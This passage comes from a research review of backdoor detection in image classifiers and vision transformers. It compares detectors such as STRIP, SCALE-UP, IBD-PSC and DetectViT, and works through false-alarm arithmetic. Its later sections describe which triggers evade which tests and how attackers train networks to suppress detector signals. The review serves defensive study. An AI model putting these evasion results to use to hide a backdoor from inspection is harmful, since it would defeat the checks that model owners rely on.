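Practical detectors get around these limits by adding assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes that the pattern for the target class is unusually small. A large trigger such as a hat breaks this assumption, and so does an unpoisoned network that happens to have a very small natural trigger. Tao and colleagues' 0.9% patch was smaller than the planted one, but the two came from different networks, and Neural Cleanse compares classes within a single network. They also report that *EX-RAY* (2021), which tries to separate injected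 triggers from natural features, found that natural triggers had caused scanners to report many unpoisoned models as backdoored.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on images with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

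or how much one more example helps. A red square does nothing if no poisoned samples contain it and controls the prediction if enough of them do, so its strength has to be high somewhere in between. To estimate strengths without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and measured how much each training image affected the prediction for every other image.

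In seven of eight tests, the estimated strength separated poisoned samples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the other, with 5% poisoning, the AUROC was only 0.609. Half the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned samples, enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the images instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. A trigger can therefore dominate predictions and still have almost no strength by this definition if the training subset already contains enough poisoned samples to teach the backdoor fully.

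Their full method, which also has to find the feature, had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of samples (20% in the difficult test) and retrained. The new networks classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly in every test, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

On an unpoisoned training set, this method would still remove whichever natural feature scored highest. Khaddaj and colleagues see little harm in that, because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would also be more useful to an attacker. Tao and colleagues similarly define a backdoor vulnerability without reference to who caused it. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 network against the patches their optimiser kept finding, the success rate of such patches fell from 95% to 27%, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Attacks that replace part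 of one image with part of another still succeeded every time. An investigator could not use either approach to find out whether somebody tampered with the data.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms if triggered images are rare. If d is the share of triggered images it catches, f its false alarm rate and π the share of incoming images that are triggered, then

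share of flags that are correct = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

If 1,000 of a million images are triggered, a detector that catches 99% of triggered images and falsely flags 1% of clean ones will flag 990 triggered images and 9,990 clean ones, so only 9% of its flags will be correct. If only 100 of the images are triggered, it will flag 99 triggered images and 9,999 clean ones, and 1% of its flags will be correct.

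The table repeats this calculation with measured false alarm rates. The rows for IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP combine Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rates for the target class and the other classes. They also use a detection rate of 100% for triggered images, which favors the detectors.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Correct flags if half are triggered | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
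| The example above | 1% | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| SentiNet, average | 4.6% | 95% | 2% | 0.2% |
| IBD-PSC, BadNets | 1.7% | 98% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| IBD-PSC, WaNet | 14.3% | 88% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 33.4% | 75% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Papers usually test detectors on about as many triggered images as clean ones, as Gao and colleagues did for STRIP and Tao and colleagues did for natural triggers. This is sensible for measuring d and f, but it makes a flag look far more trustworthy than it would be in use. Accuracy and other scores that depend on the mix of images have the same problem. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, but it is a poor measure of performance at the very low false alarm rates required for detecting rare attacks.

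If one image in 10,000 is triggered, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct. A test on 2,000 clean images can't confirm a rate that low, because even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, only about 6% of flags would be correct.

A second test can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. When one image in 1,000 contains a trigger, adding a second detector with the same 99% and 1% rates would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to 91% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Two stability tests are unlikely to have independent errors. A clean image with a dominant watermark could keep its label under both blending and brightening, and so could a clean target-class image in a network that tends to predict that class by default.

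The same calculation applies to whole models. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence flags clean ones. Some newer work does report this. In tests, HTell wrongly flagged about 2% of clean models. At that rate, if one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the models HTell flags would be backdoored.

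How much false alarms matter depends on what is done with the flagged images. Huang and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.01% of their 2.3 million CC3M training images, or about 230. Their detector scores images by how isolated their features are, not by how stable their predictions are, and they discarded the 10% with the highest scores. At that poisoning rate, at least 999 of every 1,000 discarded images were clean. Yet attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed, partly because many of the discarded images were of little use, such as notices that a picture was no longer available. It would be harder for a company to justify rejecting a tenth of its customers' photographs.

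## Triggered images whose predictions are not stable

Stability tests can also wrongly pass a triggered image as clean. This happens when the target label depends on something the test damages, which may be the image content or the trigger itself.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

In 2019, Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a source-specific trigger for CIFAR-10. With the trigger added, the network classified nearly all images from seven source classes as "horse" but few images of ships or trucks, so its response depended on what each image showed.

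Gao and colleagues compared 2,000 clean images with 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two groups' entropy distributions differed, and images with extremely low entropy were more likely to carry the trigger. But choosing a useful cut-off would require known triggered images, and someone using STRIP has only clean ones. The researchers concluded that STRIP doesn't work against source-specific triggers and left the problem to later research.

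STRIP's choice of images to blend helps explain the failure. When it blends a stamped airplane with a ship, the trigger appears on an image that is partly a ship, and the network has learned to label stamped ships correctly. About a fifth of the blends would contain a ship or a truck. If each of those had an entropy of 1 bit and the others had none, the score would be 0.2 bits, still below the cut-off of 0.28 for the ordinary version of this trigger. The network's predictions for many of the other blends were probably uncertain too, because any mixture of two objects gives unclear evidence about the class.

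Other complicated backdoors didn't have this effect. Gao and colleagues put ten triggers into one network, first with a different target class for each and then with one shared by all ten. With separate targets and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any class. With a shared target, it separated triggered from clean images perfectly. Each trigger worked on images of every class, so the image's content didn't matter.

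The tests published with IBD-PSC in 2024 include another source-specific attack, TaCT. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.43 and SCALE-UP's was 0.61, while IBD-PSC scored 0.99. IBD-PSC amplifies the network's later layers instead of changing the image, so it preserves the content that the trigger depends on. TeCo's score of 1.00 is harder to explain, because it had done much worse on an all-to-all attack, where the label also depends on content.

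### Warps and hidden noise

WaNet's warp and ISSBA's hidden noise work on images of every class, but in 2023 tests by Guo and colleagues, STRIP did no better than guessing on either. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.99 for BadNets, 0.48 for WaNet and 0.50 for ISSBA. All three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the drop wasn't caused by failed attacks. Three other detectors also failed on WaNet. The one that shrinks the image had an AUROC of 0.53, the one that applies a series of image changes had 0.51, and the one that looks for unnatural fine detail had 0.46.

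Images that STRIP flags can be less likely to be poisoned than images it doesn't flag. In 2026, Lin and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 training sets in which one class was twice as large as each of the others. It flagged 10.5% of the samples poisoned by WaNet and 33.2% of the clean ones.

A warp moves the edges in a picture. Blending the picture equally with an ordinary photograph halves the contrast of the warped edges and adds a second set of edges that aren't warped. ISSBA's noise is already faint, and blending halves it and covers it with the photograph's texture.

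Guo and colleagues blame these failures mostly on assumptions the detectors make, for example that the trigger is the same on every image. The IBD-PSC tests suggest this is only part of the explanation. The attacks tested include IAD, which generates a new pattern for each image, and Blend, which uses the same pattern on every image. The table gives STRIP's AUROC.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC tests | 200 ImageNet classes, IBD-PSC tests |
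|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| WaNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| ISSBA | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| IAD | not tested | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Blend | not tested | 0.45 | 0.80 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP detected IAD, whose trigger pattern changes with every image, but failed to detect Blend, whose pattern is fixed. STRIP's results depend on how much of a trigger's effect survives when the image is blended with others, and a bold pattern can survive better than a faint one whether or not it varies. On the ImageNet classes, STRIP detected Blend but not IAD, so survival also depends on the images and the network.

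### The same detector in different papers

SCALE-UP brightens an image and checks whether its label changes. Guo and colleagues designed it partly to catch the triggers that STRIP misses. The IBD-PSC tests repeated four of their CIFAR-10 experiments, with these AUROCs for SCALE-UP:

| Attack | Guo and colleagues, 2023 | IBD-PSC tests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Hardened patch | 0.969 | 0.969 |
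| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 |

Three of the four results agree to within 0.01. A difference in the detector's code or the test images would probably have affected all four, so the cause is more likely WaNet itself, which has two versions. One version also adds randomly warped images with correct labels to the training set, so that the network learns to respond only to the attacker's exact warp. The IBD-PSC tests used this version, and the IBD-PSC paper suggests that this is why MSPC, the detector that adds a mask to SCALE-UP, did worse on WaNet than in its original paper. It could also explain SCALE-UP's result.

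The poisoning rate can't explain the gap. As it rose from 2% to 10% in the IBD-PSC tests, WaNet's attack success rose from 96.8% to 99.7%. SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.77 and was lowest at 10%, so the more successful attack was harder to detect, contrary to Grosse and colleagues' correlation. AUROC also depends on the clean images, and heavier poisoning may have made the model's predictions for them more stable under brightening.

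In the printed WaNet results for the ImageNet classes, SCALE-UP and STRIP have the same AUROC (0.563) and the same value on a second measure, to three decimal places. This may be a copying error, so these results don't help settle the matter.

Results can also vary a lot between trained networks. Against BATT, the attack that rotates the image, STRIP's AUROC at five poisoning rates was 0.78, 0.65, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.45, with no clear trend. A single AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works against an attack. STRIP's failure on WaNet is better established, because its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.50 at all five rates.

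The benchmark by Lin and colleagues covers more attacks. Each table entry gives the share of poisoned training samples a detector caught, followed by its false alarm rate. The last column is for their own detector, which adds random noise to the image.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.2%, 18.9% | 95.8%, 44.0% | 95.3%, 6.8% | 96.7%, 3.2% |
| ISSBA | 40.2%, 22.8% | 90.6%, 29.8% | 90.3%, 13.6% | 89.0%, 10.9% |
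| WaNet | 10.5%, 33.2% | 85.4%, 21.1% | 88.5%, 12.1% | 90.6%, 8.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 17.6%, 10.3% | 32.6%, 4.6% | 64.3%, 14.4% | 93.8%, 24.7% |
| Narcissus | 0.0%, 0.8% | 60.5%, 17.2% | 90.5%, 22.9% | 95.6%, 16.9% |

SCALE-UP's result on WaNet corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, which is closer to the original 0.92 than to 0.67. This estimate comes from drawing straight lines on the ROC plot from that result to the points for flagging every image and flagging none.

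When Lin and colleagues used STRIP to inspect training samples, it caught few or none from the clean-label attacks Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. But in the IBD-PSC tests, which used incoming images, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.95 on Narcissus. A clean-label training sample belongs to the target class, so the network can classify it mostly from its content, and blending affects it much as it affects a clean image. An incoming image from another class gets the target label only if the trigger overrides its content, so the same backdoor can be easy to detect in incoming images even when it is hard to find in the training data.

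All of these detectors did worse when the target class was 100 times as large as each of the other classes. STRIP's detection rate for BadNets fell from 90.2% to 49.5%, IBD-PSC's for WaNet fell from 88.5% to 63.4%, and the noise test's for WaNet fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. Lin and colleagues say the older detectors did worse because they rely on class statistics, which the largest class dominates. The detectors also likely did worse because most clean images then belong to the target class, and their predictions can look as stable as those of poisoned samples.

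### Weakly learned triggers

A trigger that the network has learned poorly fails on some images and may succeed by only a small margin on others. Guo and colleagues separated these two easily confused effects in their test with 0.4% poisoning, where BadNets succeeded less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 on the images where the attack succeeded, but the reported lower bound across all triggered images was only 0.8.

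Failed attacks alone could account for that difference. If the attack succeeds on a share a of triggered images, then

AUROC on all = a × (AUROC on successes) + (1 − a) × (AUROC on failures)

If a is 0.7, the AUROC on the successes is 0.95, and the failures are indistinguishable from clean images, the overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. Someone guarding a deployed model may not mind missing the failures, since the network labels most of those images correctly. But an investigator who misses them loses evidence that somebody is trying to use a backdoor.

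The result for BadNets doesn't carry over to WaNet. In the IBD-PSC tests with 1% poisoning, WaNet succeeded on 28.6% of triggered images, and the tests then excluded the failures. On the remaining images, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.47 and STRIP's was 0.42, so predictions were slightly less stable on successfully attacked images than on clean ones. IBD-PSC still scored 0.95 and TeCo 1.00. As in the margin argument, a trigger can change an image's label but be too weak to keep it changed when the image is altered.

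*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports the same loss of signal for STRIP. Weakly effective triggers become even less effective when the images are disturbed, until the prediction entropy of triggered images overlaps with that of clean images.

A physically small trigger can still be strong. Lin and colleagues tested BadNets triggers with a length below 0.8. On MNIST with 0.3% poisoning, such a trigger succeeded only 13.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, poisoning at 10% brought attack success above 90%. Their noise test caught 99.7% of those poisoned samples, with a false alarm rate of 15.9%, because the network had learned the small trigger well enough for its predictions to be stable. The detection rate fell to 46.5% when the target class was 200 times as large as each other class.

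Lin and colleagues argue that nobody needs a defence against attacks that succeed less than half the time. Whether they are right depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works.

### Vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks such as ResNet-18. Vision transformers use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch of an image contributes. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Huang and colleagues tested older detectors alongside their own, DetectViT, against three attacks on vision transformers. Each attack used an optimised patch as its trigger and succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered images. PatchProc, one of the older detectors, alters an image patch by patch and checks whether the label changes.

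| Attack | SCALE-UP: caught, false alarms | SCALE-UP: AUROC | PatchProc: caught, false alarms | PatchProc: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 88.7%, 30.7% | 0.81 | 90.6%, 18.4% | 0.89 |
| TrojViT | 85.0%, 42.0% | 0.74 | 87.6%, 21.4% | 0.85 |
| BadCLIP | 91.8%, 65.0% | 0.66 | 87.0%, 26.8% | 0.82 |

SCALE-UP caught at least 85% of triggered images in every test, so its low AUROCs here don't mean that those images were unstable. The AUROCs were low because many clean images also kept their labels under brightening, including 65% of those in the BadCLIP test. TeCo, by contrast, caught only 55% of triggered images in the TrojViT test, while flagging 52% of clean ones.

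Vision transformers can also give stable predictions for triggered images under noise. Lin and colleagues trained one on ten ImageNet classes with a BadNets-style trigger. Across several class balances, their noise test detected between 84.5% and 96.7% of poisoned samples, with false alarm rates from 11.6% to 24.6%. The optimised patches and different datasets used by Huang and colleagues may therefore have affected their results as much as the architecture did.

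Tests that compare predicted labels can't run at all on a model that writes captions, because it has no fixed list of classes. Huang and colleagues therefore look at attention, which a vision transformer computes whatever its task. They found that a visible patch draws nearly all the heads in a layer to the same place, whereas on a clean image different heads attend to different regions. If a and a′ are the attention weights that two heads give to the patches, their overlap is

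overlap = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

Suppose an image has three patches, and two heads give them weights of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Their overlap is 0.11. If a trigger in the middle patch pulls both heads to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the overlap is 1. DetectViT averages the overlap over all pairs of heads in a layer and takes the highest average of any layer.

A faint pattern across the whole image instead makes some heads spread their attention over many patches and others focus on a few. DetectViT therefore also calculates the entropy of each head's weights and measures how much it varies between heads. On BadVision, which adds this kind of pattern to images given to a captioning model, the overlap score detected none of the triggered images and the entropy score detected 96%.

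Using both scores, DetectViT detected 100% of triggered images for BadViT, 90.8% for TrojViT, 100% for BadCLIP and 96% for BadVision. It sets each cut-off three standard deviations above the mean score of a small set of unrelated photographs. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would give a false alarm rate below 0.15% per score, but the measured rates for the two scores together ranged from 0.17% to 5.94%. The rate for TrojViT reached 20.3% when the reference set was 64 food photographs. Evidently, the unrelated photographs don't always represent the clean images the model receives.

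DetectViT examines a transformer's attention without changing the image or the network, so it isn't a stability test. When nearly all the heads in a layer attend to the trigger, they pass on little information from the other patches. This is one reason why predictions may not depend on image content, and DetectViT checks for it more directly than a stability test does. Huang and colleagues say that it can't detect backdoors activated by natural features instead of a crafted trigger, and that it may not suit transformers without the special summary token whose attention it uses.

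### Models trained to hide the signal

An attacker who controls training and knows which detector the owner will use can try to remove the signal that the detector relies on. Defence researchers have tried this against their own detectors, and the table gives some results.

| Detector | Backdoor | Effect on detection | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP (Gao and colleagues) | Large pattern | Triggered and clean images had similar entropy | Entropy of clean images always above 3.0 bits |
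| SCALE-UP (Guo and colleagues) | BadNets | AUROC fell to 0.467 | Small random noise sharply reduced attack success |
| IBD-PSC | BadNets | AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.88 | Clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.2% |
| DetectViT (Huang and colleagues) | BadViT | Still caught 100% | Clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 40.7% |
| DetectViT (Huang and colleagues) | BadCLIP | Caught 0.3% | Attack success fell from 99.99% to 14.9% |
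| DetectViT (Huang and colleagues) | BadVision | Caught none | Attack success fell from 99% to 35% |

Clean images revealed the modification in the STRIP result, which at first looks the most worrying because the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time and clean accuracy was a normal 86.6%. The clean images' mean entropy under blending was 1.11 bits in the ordinary version of this attack, but always above 3.0 in the modified network, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormality on traffic signs and point out that an owner could notice it without seeing a triggered image.

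This side effect looks accidental. To evade STRIP, a network only has to be about as uncertain about triggered images as it would normally be about clean ones. The modified network instead seems to have learned to be uncertain about all blended images. High entropy on clean images doesn't prove tampering, since Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found high STRIP scores in networks trained with strong regularisation.

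The fragility that Guo and colleagues found is less clear. Their modified attack needs a trigger that works at normal brightness and fails at higher brightness. If the trigger consists of pure black and white pixels, brightening doesn't change it, so the network's response has to depend on the rest of the picture. Either way, the trigger works under fewer conditions than before. But it could still work under slight noise, which changes an image much less than tripling its brightness does. Guo and colleagues suspect that the extra training limits how well the network generalises from the poisoned samples, but they leave the question open.

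A trigger can evade a test based on label changes only if it often fails once the test has altered the image, which is a drawback for the attacker. To evade SCALE-UP, for example, the attacker trains the network to classify brightened triggered images correctly. An owner could then stop the trigger from working by using the predictions on brightened copies, but would lose some accuracy on clean images.

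The IBD-PSC paper offers a more detailed explanation of lost accuracy, based on networks trained to be less confident about triggered images when the later layers are amplified. In the resulting BadNets model, 99.6% of misclassified clean images were assigned to the target class, compared with 14.7% in the ordinary backdoored model. The paper suggests that a network that can't rely fully on the trigger also starts to link ordinary features with the target class. But the loss of accuracy depends on the attack. With WaNet, clean accuracy was still 90.9% and attack success was 99.9%, though IBD-PSC still detected the triggered images with an AUROC of 0.999.

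Huang and colleagues' results don't support their stronger claim that nobody can suppress DetectViT's signals without destroying the attack. Their BadVision result partly contradicts it, because a backdoor that works 35% of the time and is never detected is still dangerous. The TrojViT results aren't evidence for it either, because that attack places its backdoor in the final classification stage and doesn't retrain the part of the network where DetectViT measures attention. The extra training objective therefore changed none of the figures.

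Attacks that evade detection less well can lose less attack success and clean accuracy. The IBD-PSC tests also included WaNet networks trained to keep classifying clean images correctly under amplification. The ordinary WaNet attack had an attack success of 99.7%, a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a detection AUROC of 0.984. In one of the specially trained networks, the AUROC fell only to 0.947, with attack success at 94.8% and clean accuracy at 90.6%. In the network that was hardest to detect, the AUROC fell to 0.819, but attack success dropped to 81.3% and clean accuracy to 87.9%.

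Using several different tests makes a backdoor harder to hide, because the attacker has to evade all of them at once. For example, the network that evaded SCALE-UP became unusually sensitive to noise, which a second test could detect. Even a combination of tests can't guarantee detection, because at least some attackers who control training can avoid side effects altogether. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes backdoors that leave a model looking exactly like a normally trained one.
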